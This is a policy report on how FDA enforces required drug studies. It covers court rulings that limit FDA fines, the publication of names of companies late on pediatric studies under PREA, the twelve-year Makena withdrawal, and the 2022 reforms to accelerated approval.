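FDA now has a legal reason to be cautious about fining companies, although this can't explain its caution during the nearly 17 years when it had less reason to fear losing in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a fine for fraud that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had imposed through its own judges. The Court held that the accused had a right to a jury trial under the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many civil cases.

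FDA's fines also go through judges employed by the government department seeking the fines, and vape companies soon challenged the fines in court. In *Wulferic v. FDA*, decided in August 2025, a federal court in Texas ruled for a seller of e-liquids called Vapor Lab. The court found that FDA's tobacco fines are meant to punish and deter, so the right to a jury applies unless the case falls under an exception for "public rights". This exception covers matters, such as tax collection and immigration, that the government has historically been able to decide without the courts. FDA argued that protecting public health was one of these matters, but the court disagreed. It stopped the case against Vapor Lab but refused to block FDA's fines nationwide.

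A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reached the same result on June 30, 2026. FDA had imposed a $19,192 fine on a Texas shop that made and sold unauthorized vape products. Duncan (2026) wrote for the majority in *Texas Tobacco Barn v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* that the fine violated the shop's right to a jury. He compared FDA's case to old English lawsuits over bad food and wine, and found no tradition of letting officials alone decide public-health penalties.

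The third judge dissented, objecting that the shop's offense was selling without advance permission and that English law had nothing similar (Dickos 2026, *Barn-Burned*). The majority had found a match only by describing both kinds of case very broadly.

These are tobacco cases, but the same part of the statute sets the procedure for fines over drug studies, so a drug company could make much the same argument. The dissent's reply might be stronger in a drug case, since failing to finish a clinical trial has no obvious counterpart in eighteenth-century lawsuits. That might not help FDA much under the majority's approach, because Duncan treated the fine's punitive purpose as almost enough to decide whether the jury right applies, and the FDAAA fine is also meant to deter.

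The Fifth Circuit's rulings bind courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But a company that FDA has fined can appeal in any circuit where it does business, and most large drug companies do business in Texas.

In 2026 the Supreme Court upheld fines by the Federal Communications Commission because a company that refuses to pay gets a full new trial when the government sues to collect. FDA's statute rules out such a trial, and Duncan relied on that difference. Congress could perhaps save FDA's fines by allowing one, but a company willing to fight could then make each fine slow and expensive to collect.

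In August 2026 the government decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. According to *The CMP Plot Thickens* (Dickos and Ellison, 2026), the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, accepted in a letter that public health and interstate commerce were not sufficient grounds for denying a jury. He maintained that many FDA fines could be defended on other grounds and said the government was exploring different ways for FDA to seek penalties. Dickos and Ellison think the letter also raises questions about FDA's fines outside tobacco.

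A similar case is before the appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Department of Justice (2026) wrote to that court on September 1 to explain its decision in the Texas case, and Dickos and Ellison read the letter as a sign that the department will keep defending the fines in the Washington case. The court had not ruled when they wrote on September 2.

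## Deferred studies in children, and publishing the names of late companies

Children's studies under PREA run late more often than any other kind that FDA requires. Since 2013, FDA has had to write to each company that misses the final deadline for such a study, and to publish the letter. FDA's table shows that few of the companies named in recent years have finished their studies, though this doesn't prove that publicity has no effect.

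### The duty, and why FDA usually defers it

FDA first tried to require studies in children through a 1998 regulation. A federal court ruled in 2002 that the agency had exceeded its authority, and Congress passed PREA the next year. The law applies to products with a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route into the body, according to *The Dark Side of PREA*, a legal blog post (Karst, 2026). A liquid version of an old tablet can therefore require studies in children, just as a new drug can. Drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt.

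Without studies in children, doctors still give them adult drugs but have to estimate the dose. The U.S. *Senate Report 108-84* warned that children could get too little or too much, and that it is hard to give a small child the right amount when the drug has no liquid form.

The company is supposed to submit studies in children with its application, but the drug is usually ready for adults before those studies are done. Waiting for them would keep a treatment that works from adults for years, so FDA approves the drug and sets a later due date for the studies. For new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023, that date was on average 5.6 years after approval (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025, *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*).

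A company that needs more time must ask FDA for an extension at least 90 days before the deferral expires, and the original grounds for deferral must still hold. FDA grants about 70% of these requests and had granted more than 700 extensions by 2023. McGonigle and colleagues complain that FDA's public tracking sheet gives only vague reasons, such as "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management". These don't show whether the company was unlucky or hardly tried.

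### What happens after a missed deadline

The law does not let FDA withdraw a drug because a company neglected a children's study, probably because Congress wanted to protect the adults who rely on the drug. A U.S. Senate report on an earlier version of the bill described this limit. Stopping sales of a misbranded drug or seizing its stock would also take it away from adults. Until February 2026, the law barred fines as well.

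In 2012 Congress added a milder sanction, the public noncompliance letter, in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act (FDASIA). If a company misses the due date for its children's study, FDA must send it a letter, though the agency can still choose whether to seek a fine. The company has 45 days to reply in writing. Sixty days after sending the letter, FDA posts it online with the reply, minus any trade secrets. FDA also tells its Pediatric Advisory Committee.

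The company can avoid the letter by asking for an extension or a waiver by the due date, unless FDA refuses the request. It can also ask for an extension in its reply to the letter, so it may still get more time after missing both the 90-day cutoff and the deadline. FDA's *Non-Compliance Letters under 505B(d)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, the public table of these letters, keeps the company's entry after the case is over. FDA adds a date to the entry when it accepts the study or excuses the company from doing it.

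### The letters about Trulance

On September 17, 2020, FDA sent a noncompliance letter to Salix Pharmaceuticals, which sells the constipation drug Trulance. A due date had therefore already passed, although the table doesn't give it. Salix replied on October 20. FDA sent more letters in June 2022, March 2023 and December 2024, and Salix answered each within the 45 days.

On December 27, 2024, four days after the last reply and more than four years after the first letter, FDA granted an extension that Salix had requested. The extension put the study it covered back on schedule in FDA's annual count. The table names only the product, Trulance, so the letters may concern different studies with different due dates. It doesn't record a finished study for any of the letters.

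The case of Natroba, a head lice treatment, went better at first. FDA wrote to its maker on December 3, 2013, and accepted the study on December 30, 2014. But Natroba was back in the table in April 2026 under a different company, which FDA granted an extension in July.

### What the table records

By August 12, 2026, FDA had listed 207 letters. Counting them by the year of the letter and the outcome in FDA's comments gives this:

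| Year of letter | Letters | Fulfilled | Excused | Extension granted | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 26 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 2014 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2015 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2016 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2017 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2019 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2020 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 2021 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| 2022 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
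| 2023 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2024 | 36 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 2025 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 2026 (to August 12) | 17 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 207 | 34 | 21 | 21 | 131 |

In nine of the 21 excused cases, FDA replaced the requirement with a revised one. Twenty entries list no reply from the company, so about one company in ten ignored a letter it knew FDA would publish.

The results got much worse after 2018. Of the 72 letters from 2013 to 2018, 29 (40%) ended with a fulfilled study, compared with one of the 64 from 2019 to 2023. The later companies have had less time, but that can't fully explain the drop. Twelve of the 13 fulfilled cases from 2013 were resolved by the end of 2016, and companies that got letters in 2019 have had almost seven years.

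Some of the drop may come from poor record-keeping. Of the 21 extensions FDA noted, 20 appear beside letters from 2024 or later, so FDA may not have recorded earlier ones. A study may also be finished even if its comment is empty.

### How many studies companies finish

In a 2025 study, McGonigle and colleagues followed 338 children's studies that FDA required when it approved 166 new drugs from 2011 to 2023. They took the due dates from approval letters and used archived copies of FDA's database to find studies no longer listed there. Of the 338, 222 were due by the end of 2024. Companies had sent FDA reports for 122 of these (55%), but only 54 reports (24% of the 222) had arrived by the original due date. FDA had extended or replaced 126 of the 222 studies, which delayed their due dates by an average of 2.9 years.

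Under the original timetables, companies should have finished 92% of the studies within ten years of approval, but they finished an estimated 60%. Earlier research on other groups of drugs gives similar figures at five years, with roughly a quarter of studies finished.

Late studies delay updates to the labels that doctors read. Of the 117 drugs with studies due by the end of 2024, 64 had information about children added to their labels from those studies. The label changed after 5.7 years on average when FDA approved the drug for children, and after 8.3 years when the studies failed to show that it was safe and effective for them. Doctors need to know about the failures at least as urgently as the approvals. Only seven drugs were in the second group, though, so the difference may not hold up.

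The other study, on the letters themselves, is McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*. It covers 137 studies that FDA required for new drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Sixty-five of them fell behind schedule at some point, and FDA sent letters about nine. Companies later completed two of the nine. The other seven were still delayed at the end of 2024, a median of 4.1 years after the letter.

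FDA can send a letter only after a company misses the deadline for its final report, which may help explain why it sent only nine for 65 late studies even though the law makes this sanction compulsory. A company can start its trial three years late without being named, and it can also avoid being named by getting an extension before the deadline. McGonigle and colleagues say it is also unclear how consistently FDA sends the letters.

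### Whether naming companies makes them finish

Two completed studies out of nine is a poor result, and the results in the table since 2019 look no better. At the least, late studies often remain unfinished several years after a public letter.

We can't tell from these figures how much difference a letter makes, because nobody knows how many of the same studies companies would have finished without one. Comparing them with late studies for which companies got no letter wouldn't answer the question either. A company gets a letter when it has missed the final deadline and has no pending request for more time, so the named studies were probably in worse shape already. A fair test would compare similar late studies that FDA did and didn't name, ideally with FDA choosing at random which to name.

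The successes are hard to interpret too. FDA wrote to Insys about its oral solution Syndros on February 7, 2017. The company replied ten days later, and FDA recorded the requirement as fulfilled that October. Few companies could plan, recruit for and finish a trial in children, then get FDA's decision, in eight months, so most of the work was probably done before the letter arrived. The same may be true of many cases from 2013, when FDA sent its first letters and had older lapses to deal with.

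Publicity might also work on companies that never appear in the table, by making them hurry to finish their studies so that FDA won't name them. But the easiest way to avoid being named is to ask for more time before the deadline, and FDA usually agrees. The letter therefore gives companies a stronger reason to ask for an extension than to finish the study.

The table's effect also depends on who reads it. It lists Merck, Pfizer and Gilead, but also many small companies selling new versions of old drugs, such as ephedrine or potassium phosphates injections. Hospitals buying ephedrine are unlikely to check whether its maker owes FDA a children's study. For such a company, the letter may have little consequence beyond the time it takes to answer.

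### Hard studies and weak sanctions

These trials are difficult to run. Some of the diseases are rare in children, and several companies may be looking for the same patients. Researchers need consent from parents and, where possible, agreement from the child, and they have to keep risks especially low.

The completion rates partly support this explanation. Companies finished 71% of the studies that mainly measured how the drug moves through a child's body and acts on it, but only 47% of those testing whether the drug works, which usually need more patients and time. They finished 64% of studies of drugs for infections and 40% of studies of drugs that act on the nervous system. All the companies faced the same sanctions under PREA, so something else must explain the differences. Age seems to matter less than one might expect, since McGonigle and colleagues found no clear difference in completion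 between studies that included newborns and those that included teenagers.

This evidence does not show whether a stronger sanction would help. Companies finish adult studies on time more often, although those studies have shorter timetables. The threat of a fine, which did not apply to PREA studies until this year, might explain part of the gap. But FDA is not known to have imposed such a fine, and it is easier to enroll participants in adult trials.

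The market for a drug in children is often small, and Karst argues that the cost of the studies can make a profitable drug unprofitable. The company must still do the studies, however little the drug earns.

Europe has its own law requiring children's studies and has had similar trouble. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials under the Paediatric Regulation* looked at medicines authorized for adults from 2010 to 2014. It found that after a median of seven years from publication of the study plans, companies had completed 38% of the required studies. They were 89% less likely to complete a study planned for after authorization than one planned for before it. Deferral itself may make completion less likely, but companies probably also defer the hardest studies.

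### Fines since 2026, and a reward for finishing

On February 3, 2026, a new law ended the ban on fines for neglected children's studies. Before fining a company, FDA must send it a noncompliance letter, wait 45 days for the reply, and decide whether the company showed "a lack of due diligence". The new provision doesn't define that phrase. FDA still can't withdraw the drug, and it can't penalize a company that has stopped selling it. FDA's reports to Congress must now list every penalty with the drug, the company and the amount.

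The House-passed version of the *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act* allowed penalties only for failures at least 180 days after enactment. If the final law kept that rule, FDA could penalize only failures from August 2026 onward, and it is too early to look for results. The fines may also raise the same doubts about jury trials as FDA's other fines.

Karst suggests that a company could get around the duty because PREA doesn't cover generics. It could win approval for a generic copy of its own drug, ask FDA to withdraw the original approval, and keep selling the copy. He knows of no company that has done this.

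FDA also has a voluntary scheme, which Congress created in 1997. The agency sends a company a written request for studies in children, and the company may decline. If it carries out the studies as requested, it gets six more months of protection from competitors. Six months of Januvia's sales in 2012 came to about $2 billion. Merck would have kept some of those sales after generic copies arrived, but the reward could still be far larger than the $15.1 million maximum fine for a late safety study. A company can't get the extension by promising to do the studies later.

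It is less clear how often companies finish the studies they accept. The U.S. Code requires FDA to tell Congress how many requests companies have accepted and declined, but not how many of the accepted studies were completed. A high completion rate wouldn't prove that rewards work better than penalties, because companies can decline studies they expect to be slow or expensive, which they can't do under PREA. The reward is also worth little to the maker of an old drug that already has generic competitors. If companies decline and doctors still need the information, FDA can require other assessments or put the drug on a list for study, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law.

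## Makena: twelve years from conditional approval to withdrawal

Makena was a hormone injection for women at risk of giving birth too early. FDA gave it accelerated approval on February 3, 2011, on condition that the sponsor complete a confirmatory trial. The sponsor did so, whereas many companies are years behind on studies FDA requires of them. In March 2019, the sponsor announced that the drug had neither made newborns healthier nor prevented early births. FDA withdrew the approval on April 6, 2023, so Makena was on the market for 12 years, including four after the confirmatory trial had failed.

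### Why FDA approved it

A birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy counts as preterm, and preterm babies are more likely to die or to have serious health problems. Makena was for women who were expecting one baby and had already had a spontaneous preterm birth. They received weekly injections from about the fifth month until week 37, up to 20 in all.

The evidence came from one trial of 463 women at 19 American university centers. In that trial, 37% of the women on Makena delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) explains why the agency hesitated for five years over this result.

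The time of delivery was a substitute for what mattered, the newborn's health. FDA calls it an "intermediate clinical endpoint", and in accelerated approval it serves the same purpose as a surrogate endpoint such as tumor shrinkage. The substitute is reasonable because babies born later are generally healthier, but it can fail. If an unrecognized problem in the uterus sets off early labor, a drug that prolongs the pregnancy could leave the baby worse off. Extra time in the womb also more clearly helps a baby who would otherwise be born at 27 weeks than one who would be born at 36.

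The researchers hadn't designed the trial to measure newborns' health. At FDA's request, the sponsor later counted the babies who had died or had at least one of several serious complications. They made up 11.9% of babies in the Makena group and 17.2% in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2006 FDA's outside advisers voted 19 to 2 that this was not substantial evidence of a benefit to babies. They also voted 16 to 5 that preventing births before 37 weeks was not an adequate substitute for such a benefit. FDA changed its position on the 37-week measure after the sponsor reapplied in 2010, because newer research had found that babies born at 34 to 36 weeks were at higher risk than babies born at term.

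The trial's planners had expected 37% of untreated women to deliver early, which turned out to be the rate among women on Makena. The rate in the placebo group was far higher than expected, and both FDA and its advisers wondered whether that had made the drug look effective. More than a quarter of the women also came from a single center, the University of Alabama. FDA left these doubts to the confirmatory trial.

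### Recruiting for PROLONG

The sponsor had started that trial, called PROLONG, in 2009. It planned to enroll 1,700 women, giving about two thirds of them Makena and the rest placebo injections. Neither the women nor their doctors would know who received which. FDA foresaw that Americans would be hard to recruit once they could buy the drug, so it advised the sponsor to recruit at least 170 women in the United States and Canada before expanding abroad.

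After approval, an American woman who joined the trial had a one-in-three chance of getting placebo for her whole pregnancy, even though her doctor could prescribe Makena. The patient representative at a later FDA hearing said that if the drug was on the market, "I would find a way to get it" (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*).

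Most of PROLONG's 391 American participants had enrolled before the approval. The sponsor recruited most of the others in Russia (621) and Ukraine (420), for a total of 1,708 women in nine countries. Although it recruited largely in places where Makena wasn't on sale, the trial took until 2018 to finish.

That was later than planned. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA Approves Drug to Reduce Risk of Preterm Birth* (2011) reported that a follow-up study of participants' children would finish in about 2018. The children had to be born during PROLONG and then grow old enough to assess, so the main trial should have ended well before 2018.

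### What PROLONG found

PROLONG had two main outcomes, and Makena had to do better than placebo on both. One was birth before 35 weeks. The other was the share of newborns who died or had at least one of five serious complications, such as severe bleeding in the brain.

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn died or had a serious complication | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.05 (0.68 to 1.61) |
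| Birth before 35 weeks | 11% | 12% | 0.95 (0.71 to 1.26) |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 23% | 22% | 1.06 (0.88 to 1.28) |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 5% | 5% | 0.92 (0.60 to 1.42) |

A relative risk of 1 means no difference between the groups, and the interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Makena's accelerated approval depended on two claims, that the drug delays births and that delaying births makes newborns healthier. FDA had thought the first was established and wanted PROLONG mainly to test the second. But Makena didn't delay births in PROLONG, so the trial couldn't show whether delaying them would have helped. FDA called it "highly unusual, if not unique" for a drug with accelerated approval to fail on the substitute measure itself. It said it would not have approved Makena at all if it had seen both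 trials at the start.

### From the result to the withdrawal

AMAG, which then owned Makena, announced the result on March 8, 2019. FDA's advisory committee met on October 29 and voted 16 to 0 that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to newborns. It also voted 13 to 3 that the two trials together did not provide substantial evidence that Makena prevents preterm birth. The committee recommended withdrawal by only 9 to 7.

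Companies often withdraw a drug voluntarily when its confirmatory trial fails, but AMAG wanted to keep Makena on sale while it ran further studies. In February 2020 it asked FDA for a meeting to discuss two observational studies, which would compare women who took Makena with women who didn't, without random assignment. FDA at first called the meeting premature because it was still considering the committee's views, and later rejected the plan as inadequate. On October 5, 2020, the agency formally proposed to withdraw Makena's approval.

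The proposal didn't take the drug off the market. Under the procedure that applied until the end of 2022, which the regulations call "expedited", the company had 15 days to ask for a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence. An advisory committee then had to attend the hearing and advise before the commissioner, or a delegate, made a final decision. The law allowed FDA to withdraw a drug if its confirmatory trial failed, but didn't require it to. Witten's summary of these rules lists no deadlines for FDA.

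| Step | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From PROLONG's result to the committee's vote | October 29, 2019 | 8 months |
| To FDA's proposal to withdraw | October 5, 2020 | 11 months |
| To the company's full response | December 4, 2020 | 2 months |
| To FDA's agreement to hold a hearing | August 18, 2021 | 8 months |
| To the end of the hearing | October 19, 2022 | 14 months |
| To the presiding officer's report | January 19, 2023 | 3 months |
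| To the final decision | April 6, 2023 | 2½ months |

The company was not the main cause of the delay after October 2020. AMAG took no more than nine days to ask for a hearing, and an extension to submit its evidence added only a few weeks. FDA then took more than eight months to grant the hearing, and Witten doesn't say why. During that time Covis Pharma bought AMAG and took over the dispute. Janet Woodcock, FDA's acting commissioner, had stepped aside because of her earlier involvement with Makena, so the chief scientist handled the request.

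The longest step was preparing for the hearing, which took 14 months. Witten, a senior official from another part of FDA who presided over the hearing, spent the year before it settling disputes over documents, drafting the committee's questions and finding suitable experts. She asked both sides what expertise the committee needed and asked professional societies to nominate people. Nine of the 16 members were temporary. This work made the hearing fairer, and Covis's document requests probably account for some of the time, but 14 months is still long for preparing a three-day hearing about two finished trials.

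Congress changed the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, while FDA was still considering the case, but the new law left ongoing cases under the old rules.

### Covis's case for keeping Makena

Covis agreed that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to newborns, but argued that the trial was a poor test of the drug and that the first trial's result still stood.

Covis Pharma's main argument was that the two trials had enrolled different women. It described PROLONG's participants as a low-risk population, mostly outside the United States (Covis Pharma, 2022). Only 22% of PROLONG's placebo group delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of the placebo group in the first trial. Michael Greene, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy, and his colleagues similarly argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that PROLONG's much lower proportion of Black women had probably contributed to the different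 result (RAPS, 2020).

Recruiting patients abroad made it possible to finish PROLONG, but the sponsor then used that foreign recruitment as its main reason for discounting the trial. This is a serious problem for any trial that a company has to run abroad because its drug is already on sale at home, since even if the trial is well run, the company can still argue that it enrolled the wrong patients.

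FDA had good answers to the argument that the trials got different results because they enrolled different populations. That explanation requires Makena to work better in some groups of women than in others, and neither trial gave consistent evidence of that. In the first trial, early births fell among both Black and non-Black women. In PROLONG, FDA found no effect in either group, or among the American participants, who were almost as numerous as all the women in the first trial. FDA also argued that the first trial's placebo group, rather than PROLONG's, was unusual. In a study of women in Georgia who had already had a preterm birth, 20% of white women and 26% of Black women had another, compared with 28% of American women on placebo in PROLONG.

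Covis also identified a high-risk group of 87 PROLONG participants who seemed to benefit from Makena, and proposed limiting the drug to women like them while it ran a new trial. But the company had chosen the group after seeing the results, and in a trial of 1,708 women some small group will usually appear to benefit by chance. Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating".

Covis's second argument was that PROLONG was too small. Early births were less common than its planners had expected, which reduced the trial's chance of detecting a real effect. FDA calculated that PROLONG still had a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in births before 37 weeks, roughly the reduction in the first trial. The confidence interval made a reduction of more than 12% unlikely.

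FDA's reply is weaker for the other outcomes. Only 88 newborns in PROLONG died or had one of the listed complications, and the confidence interval for that outcome includes a reduction of almost a third, so the trial could have missed a benefit that large. But it showed no sign of one, and it is hard to see how Makena would have produced it without delaying births. Committee member Susan Ellenberg said the argument about the trial's size would have interested her if the results had leaned in the drug's favor, but they hadn't.

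The third argument was that women at risk had no other approved treatment. Covis said that withdrawal would hurt Black women most, because they have more preterm births, and that some patients would turn to versions mixed by pharmacies under weaker quality controls. FDA answered that Makena had known risks, including blood clots and depression, but no proven benefit.

She also said that the evidence didn't prove Makena ineffective, and Witten agreed. The outcome therefore depended partly on the burden of proof. If FDA had needed to prove that Makena didn't work, it would probably have lost, since no trial can rule out every small benefit. Under the law, FDA could withdraw approval because the evidence no longer showed that the drug worked.

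### Whether a new trial needed the drug on sale

Covis wanted to keep selling Makena during another randomized trial, and argued that women would join more readily if the drug were still FDA-approved. In Covis's survey, 78% of health care providers said they were likely to recommend a placebo-controlled trial of an approved product. FDA pointed out that the question didn't specify whether the product was approved for the same use that the trial would test. A doctor might enroll a patient in a trial of an arthritis drug for a new use, but refuse to enroll her in a trial where she might get a placebo instead of a drug already approved for her condition.

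PROLONG was better evidence of how sales affect recruitment than a survey was, because American women had mostly stopped enrolling once they could get Makena outside the trial. Most of the committee agreed that continued sales would make it harder to recruit patients. One member disagreed, saying that patients would be wary of joining a trial of a drug that FDA had just taken off the market. FDA expected another trial to take at least ten years. If sales had continued during that time, Makena would have been sold for two decades without a confirmed benefit.

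Covis cited the lung cancer drug Iressa because FDA had left it on sale after a confirmatory trial failed. FDA replied that the trial had produced clear evidence of an effect in some patients. Later studies also failed to confirm a benefit, and Iressa's maker withdrew the drug. Further trials by the company then showed that Iressa helped patients whose tumors had a particular mutation, and FDA approved it for that group. Covis was right that a drug can fail in a broad population and still help some people in it, but Iressa's maker proved this after it had stopped selling the drug.

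### The decision, and the two delays behind it

At the hearing in October 2022, the committee voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to newborns. It voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective in preventing preterm birth. It also voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market during a new trial. This recommendation was much clearer than the 9 to 7 vote in 2019, although no new trial of Makena in the women it was approved for had appeared since then. The committee's membership had largely changed and FDA had analyzed the subgroups in detail, and either may explain the shift.

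Covis asked for a wind-down period so that sales could end gradually. FDA instead made its decision effective the day it announced it, April 6, 2023, and withdrew the generic versions too. It didn't recall the stock that doctors and pharmacies already had. FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* acknowledges that some might use their remaining stock, and that pharmacies may still prepare the active ingredient under certain conditions.

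Makena was on sale for eight years and one month before the sponsor announced PROLONG's result, and for another four years and one month afterwards. The first delay came mostly from the difficulty of running a placebo-controlled trial of a drug that patients could already get. A fine might not have shortened it much, since the sponsor had started the trial early and was already recruiting abroad. The second delay was spent deciding how to respond to the result. A faster trial would have started that dispute some years earlier without making it shorter.

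The sponsor could sell the drug throughout both periods. The company also had seven years of protection from competitors under a law that rewards companies for developing drugs for rare conditions, according to FDA (2011). Those seven years, counted from the approval, ended in February 2018, more than a year before anyone outside the trial learned its result.

Publishing the PROLONG result reduced use of Makena before FDA acted. The sponsor told the hearing that use had fallen by 45% since publication. More than half of the earlier use therefore continued, while professional societies still recommended the drug or advised doctors to consider it.

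FDA's annual count of overdue studies leaves out delays like the second one, because it covers only open studies, and a drug can stay on sale long after its study has closed.

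## Accelerated approval after the 2022 reform

On December 29, 2022, while FDA was still deciding what to do about Makena, Congress changed the law on accelerated approval. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) lets FDA require that a confirmatory trial has begun before it approves the drug. It also gives FDA a simpler way to withdraw a drug if the trial fails. FDA has used the new procedure against an unwilling company once. It is still hard to tell whether trials now finish sooner.

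### The record before the reform

According to the HHS inspector general's 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, FDA's drug center granted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to the end of 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Thirty-five of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, including one that was almost 12 years late.

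Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs involved, whose benefits the sponsors had not confirmed. This total doesn't measure waste, since some of the drugs may work and the programs may have spent part of the money before any deadline had passed.

In a 2023 JAMA Health Forum study, Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome counted 177 trials that FDA had required for uses approved from January 2012 to July 2021, according to HCPLive's *Follow-Up Trials for Accelerated Approval Drugs Often Miss FDA Deadline*. By September 2021, 100 of these trials had finished or come due, and 54 of the 100 were late. Sponsors had eventually completed 27 of the late trials, a median of one year after the deadline. Another 24 were still incomplete, a median of 1.8 years after it. Of the cancer trials, 46% were late, compared with 93% of the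 others, which numbered only about 16.

These figures look much worse than the 17% of accelerated approval studies that FDA counted as off schedule in September 2024, partly because Deshmukh and colleagues left out trials that weren't yet due.

### What Congress changed

Under FDORA, FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be underway before approval, or within a set time afterwards. The lymphoma drug Folotyn shows the problem this is meant to solve. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), an assessment for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), describes how FDA approved Folotyn in 2009, before the confirmatory trials had started. Recruiting patients for a trial became harder as doctors came to use the drug routinely. The sponsor also failed to settle on a dose for use with other drugs, and in 2019 Folotyn passed to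 another company. The trial now planned is due to finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

FDA can also set the terms of the trial, including enrollment targets, the protocol and a completion date. It could already withdraw a drug if the sponsor didn't pursue the trial with "due diligence", but the meaning of that phrase had long been unclear. A missed enrollment target gives FDA specific evidence that a sponsor may not be diligent, possibly years before the final report is due. However, Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine (2025), in *When is a Confirmatory Trial “Underway” or Conducted with “Due Diligence”*, interpret FDA's draft guidance to mean that a sponsor might miss its dates and still count as diligent if it took the right steps to meet them, such as adding trial sites when recruitment was slow.

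Sponsors must now report on these trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The U.S. Code also requires FDA to publish the information promptly, in an easily searchable form. Under annual reporting, if recruitment stopped just after a report, FDA might not learn of it for almost a year. The new schedule cuts that delay to about six months, provided sponsors submit the reports.

Congress also added failing to pursue a confirmatory trial diligently to the U.S. Code's list of prohibited acts, making it an offense in itself. Unlike withdrawing approval, taking the company to court over this offense could leave the drug on sale.

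The new withdrawal procedure replaces the kind of hearing that took 14 months to prepare in Makena's case. FDA must give the sponsor notice and an explanation, and the sponsor can appeal in writing and meet the commissioner or a delegate. The public can also comment. An advisory committee has to meet only if the sponsor asks for one and no committee has already advised FDA on the withdrawal. But Gaffney (2024) points out in *Accelerated Removal* that Congress set no time limits for these steps, and that the sponsor may keep selling the drug until they are finished.

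FDA still chooses whether to require an early start, and whether to propose a withdrawal.

### What "underway" means

Congress didn't define "underway". FDA proposed a definition in January 2025, in draft guidance with three conditions:

- The trial has a target completion date that fits a diligently run trial, given the disease, the other treatments available and the likely speed of recruitment.
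- The sponsor's progress and plans give FDA enough reason to expect the trial to finish on time. FDA looks at how many patients have enrolled, how fast they are enrolling and how many sites are open.
- Enrollment has begun.

FDA may demand more before approving a drug if approval is likely to drive patients away from the confirmatory trial. This is most likely when the trial assigns some patients to placebo and enrolls the kind of patients who could get the approved drug from their doctors. In such cases FDA may want all or most of the patients enrolled before it approves the drug. It also advises sponsors to recruit Americans first, because they will be able to get the drug outside the trial once it is approved.

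FDA might not require an early start to the confirmatory trial for some rare diseases with very few patients and no good treatment. It is also less concerned about timing when the normal course of a rare disease is clear enough to show whether the drug works without assigning patients at random. A sponsor can also run a single trial in which an early measure supports the accelerated approval and a later one confirms the benefit. FDA will generally count that trial as underway if it expects the trial to finish on time.

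FDA's decisions before the draft came out show how much discretion it has. In February 2024 it approved Amtagvi, a treatment for melanoma. A month before the approval, the drug's confirmatory trial had randomized five of a planned 670 patients and opened 10 of 120 sites. In March 2024 FDA refused to approve Regeneron's odronextamab for two kinds of lymphoma because of the state of enrollment in its confirmatory trials. Regeneron had started only a preliminary safety stage and had not yet randomized any patients, but five out of 670 is not much more reassuring than none. Richard Pazdur, then head of FDA's cancer office, said he would refuse accelerated approval without a trial underway even if the drug had shown safety and efficacy, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*.

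In May 2026, the page for FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) still carried the labels "Draft" and "Not for implementation", over a year after the comment period ended on March 10, 2025. Anbil (2026) wrote that month, in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*, that FDA had published no final guidance on its wider framework. Companies therefore can't be sure what FDA will count as "underway", but FDA can still require a confirmatory trial to be underway before approval, because that power comes from the statute. It used the power to refuse odronextamab before it had proposed a definition of the term.

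### Whether an early start gets results sooner

The companies and insurers that Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed largely agreed that the new rule helps, because patients can join the trial before the drug is on sale. The myeloma drug Pepaxto had its first confirmatory results ten weeks after approval, compared with at least 21 years for Folotyn. Those are extreme cases, though. Makena's trial began two years before approval and still ran for seven years afterward, largely because American women stopped joining. Whether a trial is underway may therefore matter less than how much of its enrollment is complete.

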